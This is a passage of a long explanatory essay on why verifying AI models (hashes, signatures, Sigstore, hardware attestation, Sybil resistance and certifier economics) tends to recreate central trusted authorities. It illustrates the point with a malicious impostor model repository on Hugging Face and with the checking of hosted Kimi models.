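# Why verification tends to recreate trusted central authorities in open AI ecosystems

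## What does it mean to verify something, and what is a root of trust?

To verify a claim is to check it before relying on it. In computing, these claims are mostly about the identity or condition of something, such as that a file is the one its publisher released, that a website belongs to the bank it names, or that a distant machine runs the software its operator advertises. The person or program deciding whether to believe a claim is called the relying party. Much of the checking uses cryptography, the mathematics of codes and signatures, but every check starts from something the relying party accepts without checking, which is called a root of trust.

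Open AI systems depend heavily on such checks. Anyone can publish a model, copy or change somebody else's, or run one as a paid service without approval, so users need another way to tell a genuine model from a forgery. The checks they adopt often depend on a trust list, a short list of roots that their software accepts, and whoever keeps the list gains power over everyone on it. A system that began without gatekeepers can therefore acquire one, meaning a party whose refusal shuts others out in practice, whatever the formal rules.

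Suppose a developer wants to use Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled on July 17, 2026. K3 is an open-weight model, which means that others can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it themselves. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot planned to release the full weights within ten days of the launch. The weights are on Hugging Face, a model hub (a site where people publish, search for and download models), under the account name moonshotai. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page under another account, b0me, uses the same model name and describes K3 as the lab would, as "our most capable model to date". The second page may hold a faithful copy, but the developer cannot tell from the name.

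The developer needs to know whether the file is intact, whether Moonshot published it, and whether it is safe. A developer who rents access from a hosting company also needs to know whether the company's server is running K3.

### Is the file intact?

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and with a secure function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. A developer who already has the correct hashes of K3's files can therefore check a download without relying on anyone else.

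The difficulty is getting the correct hashes. Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command compares local files with the checksums (hashes for detecting changes) on the hub, according to its *Hub Python Library documentation*. This catches a broken transfer or a file that someone altered on the developer's disk. But although the developer computes the hashes locally, the files and the checksums both come from Hugging Face, so the command cannot detect a wrong file served with a matching checksum.

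### Did Moonshot publish it?

An intact file can still be a forgery. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, at the address openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News (2026) reported on an impostor at Open-OSS/privacy-filter. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered it, reports that the impostors copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, a function in the script named `_verify_checksum_integrity()` fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

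The fake reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks someone almost certainly inflated these numbers, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-made patterns. Posing as many people to outvote or outrank others is called a Sybil attack, and it makes popularity a poor guide to origin. The hash check would not have caught the malware either, because Hugging Face's checksums matched whatever the impostors had uploaded.

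A digital signature is used to check who files came from. Moonshot would generate a pair of keys, keep the private one secret and publish the other. It would sign K3 with the private key, and anyone with the public key could confirm that the holder of the private key had signed exactly those files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing AI models, which come as many files. The signer lists all the files with their hashes and signs the list once.

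Anybody can generate a key pair, though, and label it "Moonshot". A certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to a name, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority (CA). *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the standard form of certificates on the internet. It allows a CA to base the binding on a technical test that the applicant holds the private key, or simply on the applicant's assertion.

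If the developer has never heard of the CA that vouches for Moonshot, they need a second certificate, in which another CA vouches for the first CA's key, and perhaps a third. Cooper and colleagues explain that these chains of certificates are necessary because a user's software starts out with only a limited number of trusted CA keys, and every other key has to lead back to one of those.

A certificate can also become unsafe before it expires. If a thief copied Moonshot's private key, the CA would have to revoke the certificate, which means withdrawing it early and telling everyone. The older method is for the CA to issue a signed list of revoked certificates every hour, day or week, so the thief may be able to use the key until the next list comes out. Asking a server about the certificate at the moment of use is quicker, but the developer then has to trust that server too, whereas a signed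 list can safely come from any machine.

With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, publishers don't have to guard a key for years. A Moonshot engineer would log in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore's certificate authority would issue a short-lived certificate tying a fresh key to that account. Public logs record each certificate and signature, so Moonshot could spot one it never asked for if someone there checked the logs. *Security model and considerations*, from PyPI, the main index of Python software, likens this arrangement to the one behind secure websites, since both make keys harder to misuse in exchange for putting a trusted party between each key and its owner.

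The developer must still tell the checking program which account to accept. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software that signs and checks models, has default settings for signing but none for verifying, because no sensible default exists. A successful check shows that a particular account signed the files. The developer must learn elsewhere that the account belongs to Moonshot, perhaps from Moonshot's website, which another CA has certified, or from the account label on Hugging Face.

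### Is it safe?

Even if all of that succeeds and the files really are Moonshot's, a valid signature shows only that someone in control of a certain account signed at a certain time, according to Sigstore's *Threat Model*. It doesn't guarantee that this person should have signed, or that the software is any good. PyPI gives the same warning about its own signed statements of origin. Both projects are admitting the limits of their own product, which is a good reason to believe them.

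The developer can do some of this work alone. Anyone who opened the script in the fake Privacy Filter could have seen that it switched off a security check and passed a command from the web to the operating system. Weights are harder to check because nobody can read through K3's 2.8 trillion parameters as they would a script, and a test covers only the inputs the tester thought to try. A developer without the means to test widely has to rely on an evaluation by Moonshot or an outside laboratory. A signature on the evaluation would confirm who wrote it, but the developer would still have to decide whether to believe it.

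### Is the remote server running it?

At one byte per parameter, K3's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so many developers will pay a company to run the model for them. These developers will see only the model's answers and have no file to hash, and the company could save money by serving a cheaper or more compressed model under the same name.

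Moonshot AI ran into this with its earlier K2 models. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, it complained that performance varied from host to host and that users had no easy way to check. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the release of K2.6, gives a fuller account. Many of the odd test scores that users reported came from misuse of the settings that control how a model picks its next word, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between other companies' services and its own.

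Moonshot's remedy is a set of tests, with its own scores for comparison. One of these is 98.4 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems whose long answers expose faults that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A matching score is good evidence against careless hosting but weaker evidence against a dishonest host, who might recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it measures, because it sells access to the same model. It has promised a public leaderboard of hosts, so the company that released the weights would also grade those who run them.

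Another approach is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about what it is and what software it is running. A protected part of the rented server would hash the software as it loaded and sign the result with a key the manufacturer had installed. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines who has to vouch for what. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the machine can report accurately. Someone also has to supply the known-good values to compare the report against, and a separate verifier may make the comparison and pass the developer only the verdict. The endorser's role is intricate enough to have its own draft document, *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026).

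### Where the checking stops

A chain of certificates, each verified with the key in the next, must go on forever, run in a circle, or stop. In practice it stops at a self-signed certificate, whose signature is verified with the key it contains. A forger could make a self-signed certificate that passes the same check. The developer's software accepts the genuine one because it came with the software or because an administrator installed it.

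NIST's *roots of trust*, from the US standards agency, defines a root of trust as a "starting point that is implicitly trusted." AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, gives a stricter definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, in which a root of trust is a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. Birkholz and colleagues likewise hold that someone must vouch for roots of trust because the system produces no evidence about them. They also distinguish trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the thing chosen. A developer can therefore trust an untrustworthy root, and no check that relies on that root will reveal the mistake.

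Some claims need no root of trust because anyone can test them alone, such as "this file has this hash" or "the holder of this key signed this list". These are self-checking claims. A relying party can accept a vouched claim, such as "this key is Moonshot's" or "this chip is genuine", only on someone else's word. Most real verification mixes the two kinds, but the developer sees a single success message.

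Cryptography reduces the number of parties the developer must trust. With a valid signature, the developer can fetch K3 from any mirror, over any network, without trusting anyone in between. More then depends on the few parties who remain. Sigstore recommends splitting its root among several keys, for example five keys with three signatures required for a change. According to Sigstore, an attacker who took control of the root could impersonate both the CA and the logs.

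A root of trust can also be local. Cooper and colleagues allow a chain to begin with a CA inside the user's own organisation, and they note that in some settings this is the one users trust most. Under the attestation architecture, an owner can enter the keys of known machines one by one. PyPI gives the example of a user who accepts the first account that signs a package and treats any later change as an alarm. These methods suit people who already know one another, or for whom a mistake on first contact would do little harm. They also leave more work to each user, and Birkholz and colleagues observe that an owner with many machines does better with a common endorser. Trust is harder to establish among strangers, and the computer scientist John Douceur proved that there are limits to what they can learn about one another without an authority.

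### Two forms of the thesis

Vouched claims always need a root of trust, but a root that the developer chose and can replace is not a central authority. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* defines centralization as a state in which one party or a small group has the exclusive ability to observe, take over, control or charge for the use of an internet function. Nottingham distinguishes this from a single point of failure. A model hub with copies of its files in ten data centres would survive a severed cable, but one company could still refuse to provide the files. Sigstore is a less clear-cut case because it divides its root among five keyholders in different organisations. Their keys are harder to steal than a single keyholder's, but the five are still a small group.

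The claim that verification brings back central authorities has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that verification requires a central authority. The weak form is that verification tends to produce one, even where the rules let anyone verify. According to Nottingham, the web's trust model requires a certificate authority (CA) as its root. This resembles the strong form, but it describes only one design, and that design needs some CA rather than a particular one. Nottingham also finds that attempts to decentralize a function often just move the centralization elsewhere, for example into its governance, which is closer to the weak form.

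Web certificates, trusted hardware, model hubs and AI certification provide tests of both, and different findings would count against each. The strong form is false if it covers all claims, since a developer can hash a file without anyone's help. The version worth testing concerns vouched claims between strangers. A single working system would refute that version if strangers could establish such claims in it and no party or small group could shut anyone out. A method that turned a vouched claim into a self-checking one would also weaken it. One example might be a mathematical proof, checkable on a laptop, that a server's answer came from one exact set of weights. The developer would still have to learn from someone which set of weights is K3's.

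The weak form describes a tendency, so a single exception would not refute it. Stronger evidence against it would be many verification systems that had been widely used for years, with numerous roots, users who move easily among them, and no root whose refusal is enough to shut someone out. The weak form would also be much less convincing if comparable services that verify nothing turned out to be just as concentrated, because economies of scale, which Nottingham counts among the causes of concentration, would then explain the short lists well enough on their own.

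## Can strangers be told apart without an authority?

The suspicious likes on the fake Privacy Filter are an example of a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. A user might leave copies of a file with three strangers so that losing one copy does no harm. If the three strangers are one machine under three names, all the copies can vanish together.

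Douceur separates entities from identities. An entity is a real participant, such as a computer. An identity is what other entities see of it across messages, for example the hash of a public key. A correct entity follows the rules and presents one identity, while a faulty entity can do anything its resources allow, including present many identities. In his model, entities communicate only by broadcast, and every message arrives within a fixed time. Real networks are less reliable, but an attack that succeeds under these conditions will also succeed under worse ones.

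Without a trusted agency, a member of such a system can learn about a newcomer only from its own tests or from other members. Douceur calls testing the newcomer direct validation. In indirect validation, a member accepts a newcomer because enough identities it has already accepted vouch for it. Four lemmas describe how these two methods can fail.

### Testing newcomers directly

Two entities can prove to a third that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A test therefore has to use up a limited resource. The tester can demand a reply within a short time, or ask the newcomer to store a large amount of unique data and produce random pieces of it. It can also send a random number y and ask for x and z such that the binary hash of x, y and z joined together ends in n zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single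 hash.

By Lemma 1, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can present g = ρ identities. Any test must be easy enough for the weakest honest member to pass, so the attacker can pass it ρ times.

Suppose a network has 1,000 honest members and an attacker has 40 times the resources of the weakest honest member. If everyone takes the test at the same time, the attacker can present 40 identities, which is under 4% of the total and a share that many systems could tolerate.

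According to Lemma 2, the limit disappears if the tests are not simultaneous, because the attacker can pass one test and then reuse the same resources under new names. If each test lasts ten minutes, the attacker gains 40 identities every ten minutes and outnumbers the honest members after 26 rounds, or a little over four hours. Storage is a partial exception, since the tester can keep asking for new pieces of the data and drop any identity that fails. But to work, the test has to fill most of a member's disk, which leaves little room for anything else.

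### Letting members vouch for one another

Testing everyone is a lot of work, so a member might accept any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. Lemma 3 shows that a set F of attackers can then present as many identities as they like if there are at least q of them (|F| ≥ q), or if their combined resources r_F are at least (q + |F|) × r_M, where r_M is the resources of the weakest member. With those resources, they can pass the direct test q times between them, and those q identities can vouch for any number of others. The extra |F| allows for rounding, since each attacker may have leftover resources too small for another identity.

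The formula guarantees success for the attacker with 40 times the weakest member's resources whenever q is 39 or less. Requiring 40 vouchers also fails, because 40 is a whole number and nothing is lost to rounding. The attacker's 40 identities can vouch for a forty-first, and so on without end. Requiring 50 vouchers would stop this attacker, but not two such attackers working together, who would have 80 identities.

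Even 50 vouchers are not enough if honest members run their tests at different times. By Lemma 4, an attacker no stronger than the weakest member can then present g = |C| / q identities, rounded down, where |C| is the number of honest members. The attacker divides the 1,000 members into 20 groups of 50 and shows each group a different identity while the other groups are not testing. Each group vouches for the identity it saw, so all 20 are accepted. The attacker with 40 times the resources could show 40 identities to each group, or 800 in total. Those 800 could then vouch for an unlimited number of others, since each new identity needs only 50 vouchers.

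Testing all at once is feasible for puzzles, at least in theory. A newcomer who receives puzzles from many members can combine them and solve them as one long puzzle, and each member can check that its own puzzle is included. If two identities submit the same combined puzzle, the tester knows one entity is behind both. Storage tests probably can't be shared this way, because data stored for one tester takes up space that another tester's data needs.

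### What the lemmas prove

Without an authority, members can limit Sybil attacks only if they all have nearly equal resources, test every identity at the same time, and require more vouchers than there are faults in the whole system. Douceur proved his lemmas, but his conclusion that no large system can meet these conditions is an empirical judgement. Later evidence supports it. In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated that the richest of Bitcoin's participants had more than 66,000 times as much computing power as a participant at the 15th percentile, far above a factor of 40.

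The result concerns whether identities are distinct, not whether their owners are honest or competent. An authority could confirm that every account on Hugging Face belonged to a different person, and one of those people could still upload malware. Distinctness also doesn't establish who the owners are, so a developer could know that two keys have different owners without knowing which key is Moonshot's.

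Douceur's result also leaves room for many kinds of authority. Douceur describes the authority as "logically centralized", meaning that everyone relies on a common source to match identities to entities. Several organisations could run that source together, as the certificate authorities in a browser's root store do. Some systems rely on such an authority implicitly. CFS, a storage system, identified machines partly by their internet addresses and so depended on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those addresses. EMBASSY used keys built into hardware and so depended on the company behind the hardware. Designers who overlook such a dependency may not anticipate the effects of a change to it. Douceur warned that a planned privacy feature for internet addresses would weaken CFS.

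### Using distance

Bazzi and Konjevod, in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, found a way around part of the problem. They noticed that a user often needs to know only that enough identities are distinct, not which ones. They also used the fact that every machine has a physical location, which Douceur's model leaves out.

Two honest machines, A and B, are a distance d apart. Each sends a message to a newcomer and times the reply. An attacker can delay a reply to seem further away but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. If the attacker is within d/2 of A, none of its identities can appear to be within d/2 of B. A user who stores a file with ten identities near A and ten near B therefore knows that at least ten different machines have it, provided there is only one attacker.

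The method is weaker against an attacker with machines in many places. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues point out in *SybilLimit* that a related defence based on network position fails once the attacker has more than a handful of locations. Users also have to know the measuring machines' public keys and assume that most of the machines are honest. Bazzi and Konjevod argue that these machines are not a central authority, because they have no direct knowledge of the newcomers. But they are still roots of trust, and someone has to choose them.

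### Using friendships

Yu and colleagues instead tried using who trusts whom in real life as evidence. An attacker can create a million accounts and link them to one another, but can link one to an honest user only if that user agrees. Yu and colleagues' SybilLimit protocol relies on there being few such links, which they call attack edges.

Each user starts random walks through the network, moving from friend to friend, and records the last link of each walk. In a well-connected network, a short walk ends on a practically random link. If the network has m links and two honest users each record √m of them, the chance that they share at least one is about 63%, and repeating the procedure brings it close to 100%. Walks from fake accounts rarely cross into the honest part of the network, so they seldom produce a match. In a simulated network of a million honest users, SybilLimit let in about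 ten fake accounts for each real relationship between the attacker and an honest user, so an attacker would need nearly 100,000 such relationships to outnumber the honest users.

Real attackers have linked to ordinary users more easily than SybilLimit assumes. Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied more than 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011). Only about 20% had a link to another fake account. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million to ordinary users. The study doesn't refute SybilLimit's mathematics, because a Renren friendship is a weaker tie than the real-world trust SybilLimit requires, but it does show that an ordinary social network is a poor substitute for that trust.

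In *SoK*, a survey of these defences, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues found a second weakness. Honest users tend to form tight communities with few links between them, so a distant honest community can look like a cluster of fakes. To make their networks well connected enough, SybilLimit and similar protocols first remove everyone with few links. In a network of Wikipedia editors, this removed over 85% of the users, in effect treating them as fake. Alvisi and colleagues recommend a smaller goal, in which each user ranks the people around them and accepts only the top of the list. This requires no authority and helps people within a community, but it does little for strangers.

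Renren did catch fake accounts with a detector that looked for accounts that sent too many friend requests, had too many refused, and befriended people who didn't know one another. In a test, it caught 98.7% of fake accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of real ones, although Renren's earlier methods had already found those fakes. Renren began using the detector in August 2010 and banned about 100,000 accounts in six months. The detector worked without a register of real people, but it depended on a company that could see everyone's activity and remove any account it chose.

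### Signing one another's keys

PGP, a program for encrypting and signing email, is the best-known attempt to do without certificate authorities. Its users sign the keys of people whose identity they have checked, and each user decides whose signatures to believe and how many are enough. Douceur discusses this "web of trust" and concludes that vouching cannot protect a system in which an attacker could create fake identities at the start. PGP users can avoid this problem by meeting in person, which computers on a network cannot do. The method therefore works best among people who know one another or have a friend in common.

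Users also needed somewhere to find keys and signatures. Many relied on the SKS keyservers, which copied one another's contents and let anyone attach a signature to anyone else's key. In June 2019 unknown attackers flooded the keys of two well-known developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, with bogus signatures. According to *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor's account of the attack, his key received about 55,000 and Hansen's more than twice as many. GnuPG, the usual free version of PGP, could no longer import Gillmor's key from the keyservers in most cases. Checking one of Gillmor's software signatures took 145 seconds of computing time instead of less than one.

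The attack worked because the keyservers had no way to decide which signatures were worth keeping, and they could copy one another only if all of them applied the same filters. It didn't require fooling anyone about whose key was whose. Developers had known of the weakness for years. In *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* (2019), Hansen was very worried about less technical users, but not about the programmers who maintain Linux, a close-knit and technically skilled group.

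Gillmor recommended a new keyserver that prevents the flooding by leaving out other people's signatures. It also publishes the name and email address on a key only after the owner of the address has confirmed it with the operators. The server therefore no longer carries the web of trust, and users rely on its operators to check addresses. anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised people to stop using keyservers and have email domains publish their users' keys instead, which puts whoever controls the domain in charge. In both cases, users who once weighed many people's signatures now depend on one party, although in the second case that party varies by domain.

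### Replacing identity with resources

Votes are especially vulnerable to Sybil attacks. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) proves that strangers can't reliably reach agreement if nothing limits the identities or resources an attacker can use. In the problem it studies, each participant starts with a 0 or a 1, and all honest participants must end up with the same answer. If everyone starts with the same value, that value must be the answer.

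Suppose the real participants all hold 0, and an attacker invents an equally large crowd that behaves exactly like honest participants holding 1. The real participants must answer 0. If the real ones hold 1 and the invented ones hold 0, the real ones must answer 1. Both cases look the same to everyone, with one crowd holding 0 and another holding 1. Now suppose one real participant holds 0, the other real ones hold 1, and the attacker fills out both crowds with invented participants. The real participant with 0 can't tell this from the first case, so it answers 0. Those with 1 can't tell it from the second, so they answer 1. The protocol has failed because the real participants disagree. This attack works however small a share of the participants are attackers.

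Bitcoin avoids the problem by counting computing power instead of identities. Computers called miners compete to solve puzzles much like Douceur's, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to a shared record. This is called proof of work. A miner with 40 times the computing power of another has 40 times the chance of winning, whether under one name or 40. Attackers can't gain extra influence by passing tests one after another either, because every new block requires new work. As long as attackers hold less than half the computing power and messages arrive on time, participants can agree on the record with high probability. In proof of stake, which Ethereum now uses, influence depends on how much of the system's own currency a participant locks up as a deposit. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) explains that some such resource is generally necessary because,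 unlike identities, it is scarce and therefore costly.

Bitcoin is an exception to the idea that strangers always need an authority, since its users agree on a common record and nobody has to admit them. Some networks that check AI computation have borrowed the method. But it works by removing the need to tell people apart, so it can't verify who someone is. Anyone could enter a key in the record under the name Moonshot, and the miners' agreement would prove only that the entry was there.

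It is also still hard to tell who is who in Bitcoin mining. Most miners join pools, whose operators choose the transactions that go into each block. b10c.me's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) found that six pools mined more than 95% of blocks. Miners can switch pools, so operators have less power over them than that figure suggests. But several smaller pools also seemed to be passing on work from a larger one, AntPool, under their own names, so the post concluded that nobody can know how many separate operators there are. Hugging Face's users similarly couldn't tell how many people really liked the fake Privacy Filter.

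Kwon and colleagues explain that power is hard to spread evenly because a system would have to make it more expensive for one person to run ten machines than for ten people to run one each. They call the difference a Sybil cost, and in 2019 they knew of no way to impose one without a trusted third party. Charging everyone the same price per machine is not enough, because the rich can buy more machines.

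*Sybil attack vulnerability trilemma* (2024) proves that a blockchain cannot be strongly permissionless, resistant to Sybil attacks and free all at once. "Strongly permissionless" means that newcomers can eventually produce most of the blocks, whatever the existing participants do. "Free" means that taking part costs a negligible amount. By these definitions Bitcoin isn't free, and Ethereum isn't strongly permissionless, since existing owners of its currency could in theory refuse to sell any to newcomers. Ethereum counts as free only because the definition doesn't treat a deposit as a cost. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden reject the idea that proof of stake is automatically a closed system. They think being unable to buy enough of Ethereum's currency is about as far-fetched as being unable to buy enough mining machines for Bitcoin.

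The proof takes only two sentences because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. A system is defined as vulnerable to Sybil attacks if newcomers can come to produce most of the blocks at negligible cost, and any system that is both "free" and "strongly permissionless" allows this. The newcomers don't have to be one person in disguise. A million real people joining a free system would also count as an attack, since the system can't distinguish them from one person with a million names.

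## Why do a few verifiers win even where anyone may verify?

Douceur's result explains why strangers need somebody to vouch for who is who, but not why only a few parties should do it. Anyone can test the models on Hugging Face and publish the results without permission. If most users still rely on a handful of testers, the reasons are mainly economic, and the explanation starts with markets where buyers can't judge quality for themselves.

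### When buyers cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how such a market can collapse. Suppose the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should sell. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so the average car is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars sell.

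Open-weight models are usually free to download, so users mainly weigh the risk and effort of trying one. A small laboratory with an excellent model is still in the position of someone selling a good used car to buyers who can't judge its quality. Users who can't distinguish the model from a forgery may avoid unknown publishers altogether.

Akerlof lists several institutions that reduce the problem, including guarantees, brand names, chain restaurants and professional licences. But he warns that "concentrations of power" can develop around them because they are large by nature. In India, investors who feared fraud preferred companies run by established managing agencies with a reputation to protect. According to a 1964 government report that Akerlof cites, these agencies controlled about 66% of the net worth of public limited companies.

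### What users save by sharing a verifier

Suppose 1,000 users are choosing among 500 models, and each model needs a serious test. Moonshot's test of hosting companies used about 240 hours of GPU time, which can serve as an estimate for one test.

| Who does the testing | Tests | GPU-hours in total | GPU-hours per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user tests every model | 500,000 | 120 million | 120,000 |
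| Ten verifiers each test every model | 5,000 | 1.2 million | 1,200 |
| One verifier tests every model | 500 | 120,000 | 120 |

With 1,000 users, sharing a single verifier cuts testing by a factor of 1,000. But ten competing verifiers would still save 99% of the original testing, so the expense of repeated tests is a good explanation for having few verifiers and a weaker one for having only one. The saving also shrinks if users are selective. If each user needed only five models, they would run 5,000 tests in total, as many as the ten verifiers. The saving disappears when a check takes almost no effort, such as computing a hash, because users can do it themselves.

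Economist Douglas Diamond's *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (1984) studies the same saving in banking. When many people lend to one business, each of them can monitor it, or they can leave the job to a bank and also cover the cost of making sure the bank does it. A simplified version, *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, shows that delegation is cheaper when K + D is less than m × K, where K is the cost of monitoring, m is the number of lenders, and D is the cost of keeping the monitor honest. With 1,000 users per model, delegation would be cheaper as long as D was less than 999 times the cost of a test.

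Diamond's other result implies that large monitors have an advantage. If a bank's only loan fails, depositors can't tell whether the bank was careless or unlucky. A bank with hundreds of unrelated loans will almost always have enough to repay its depositors if it has monitored the borrowers, so failing to repay them is strong evidence of neglect. The cost per loan of keeping the bank honest therefore falls as the bank grows.

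This applies only partly to models. A single verifier's 500 test results are related, because a blind spot in its method would affect all of them. A bank also loses its own money when it monitors badly, whereas a verifier may lose only its reputation.

### Why honesty favours concentration

The value of a reputation depends on future business. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can take bribes. In each period, a new seller arrives with a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers would pay a price equal to the quality if they knew it. Without certificates, they pay the average, 0.5. An honest certifier offers to test the product and publish the result for a fee, p.

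Sellers with poor products don't buy certificates. If every seller below some cutoff quality q stays out, buyers assume that an uncertified product has quality q/2. A seller exactly at the cutoff receives q − p with a certificate, where p is the fee, and q/2 without one. These are equal when q = 2p, so a share 1 − 2p of sellers buy certificates. If testing costs nothing, the certifier earns the most at a fee of 0.25, when half the sellers buy.

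The certifier could also sell a false certificate for a product of quality 1. A seller who would otherwise get p for an uncertified product would pay up to 1 − p for the fake. Buyers find out when they use the product, and they never trust that certifier again. If testing is free and the certifier enjoys the full value of the bribe, honesty pays only when

1 − p ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × p(1 − 2p)

where δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. The left side is the bribe and the right side is the future profit that the certifier would lose.

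With δ = 0.9, a sole certifier stays honest at any fee between about 0.13 and 0.42, so the lowest honest fee is well above the cost of the test, which is zero here. A certifier who charged less would have too little to lose by cheating, and buyers who understood this would ignore its certificates. Strausz also finds that honesty can require a higher fee than a monopolist would choose, though in this simplest case that happens only when δ is between 0.854 and 0.857.

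When certifiers compete, each earns a smaller share of the future profit but can still be offered the same bribe. If they share the sellers equally, the formula allows only one honest certifier when δ is 0.9, three when it is 0.95, and sixteen when it is 0.99, so reputation alone doesn't always lead to monopoly. Price competition makes monopoly more likely, because certifiers undercut one another until the fee reaches the lowest level at which anyone can stay honest, and at that level a certifier needs all the business. Sellers benefit from the lower fee, which falls from 0.25 to 0.13 when δ is 0.9. Strausz calls honest certification a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can provide it more cheaply than several could.

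The same reasoning explains why sellers use outside certifiers. A company that sells one product every ten periods has little future business to lose, so buyers believe its own claims only if δ is at least 0.96. The threshold falls to 0.854 for an outside certifier who works for many such companies. A small publisher therefore needs a certifier, while a large AI laboratory that releases models constantly can rely on its own name.

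The model assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate. If they caught only half, the expected penalty would halve, and with δ = 0.9 not even a monopolist would stay honest. This assumption is a serious limitation for AI, because hidden flaws in an AI model's weights may never come to light. Stolper models a certifier that issues some inflated certificates and stays in business. Real certifiers have also been careless. In 2002 Germany recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after it emerged that a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease.

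### How little a monopoly needs to reveal

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a range of markets, an honest monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives an extreme example. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and its seller has only a rough idea which. If buyers knew the truth, a sale would be worth 1 for a good product and 0 for a bad one. Buyers who know nothing pay 0.25, less than the average of 0.5, because they have to choose how much to buy and the right amount differs for good and bad products. Suppose a certifier charges 0.25 for a certificate that contains no information. If buyers assume that any product without one is bad, every seller with any chance of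 having a good product buys the certificate, sells for 0.25 and keeps nothing, so the certifier collects all the revenue without testing any products.

The certifier can do better by offering the same empty certificate at many prices, so that sellers reveal how confident they are by what they pay. This raises the average value of a sale to 1/3. Full testing would raise it to 1/2, but the certifier chooses not to test even if testing is free, because confident sellers would gain most from informative tests and the certifier would have to leave some of that gain with them. In other versions of the model the certifier does some testing, but less than would be best for the market as a whole. A "verified" badge can therefore carry almost no information and still be powerful, because users are suspicious of anyone who lacks it.

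Simple pass-or-fail certificates can arise without a monopoly. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that they tend to dominate whenever sellers choose what information to provide, and that a monopolist sets a higher standard but tests fewer products. *Coarse Grades* argues that broad grades can inform the public better than exact ones because more sellers agree to take part. After the financial crisis, reformers wanted credit-rating agencies to charge flat fees so that they would earn nothing extra for a good rating. But *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a profit-maximising certifier limited to flat fees reveals less than it otherwise would.

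### Do rival verifiers keep one another honest?

Competition is the usual remedy for a monopoly, and Lizzeri shows that it can lead certifiers to reveal everything. Buyers will prefer the more informative certificate, so a certifier that hides too much loses business. Certifiers also have more to lose from a bad reputation when customers can go elsewhere.

Sellers usually choose the certifier, so they can shop for a lenient one. In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's 2006 model, a seller looks for the most lenient certifier that buyers will still believe. A seller with a strong product can use a lenient certifier because buyers are almost convinced already, while one with a weaker product has to accept a stricter certifier or offer buyers better terms. Buyers' knowledge of each certifier's standards therefore limits this shopping.

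Credit ratings provide a test. Companies that borrow money pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, until a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly.

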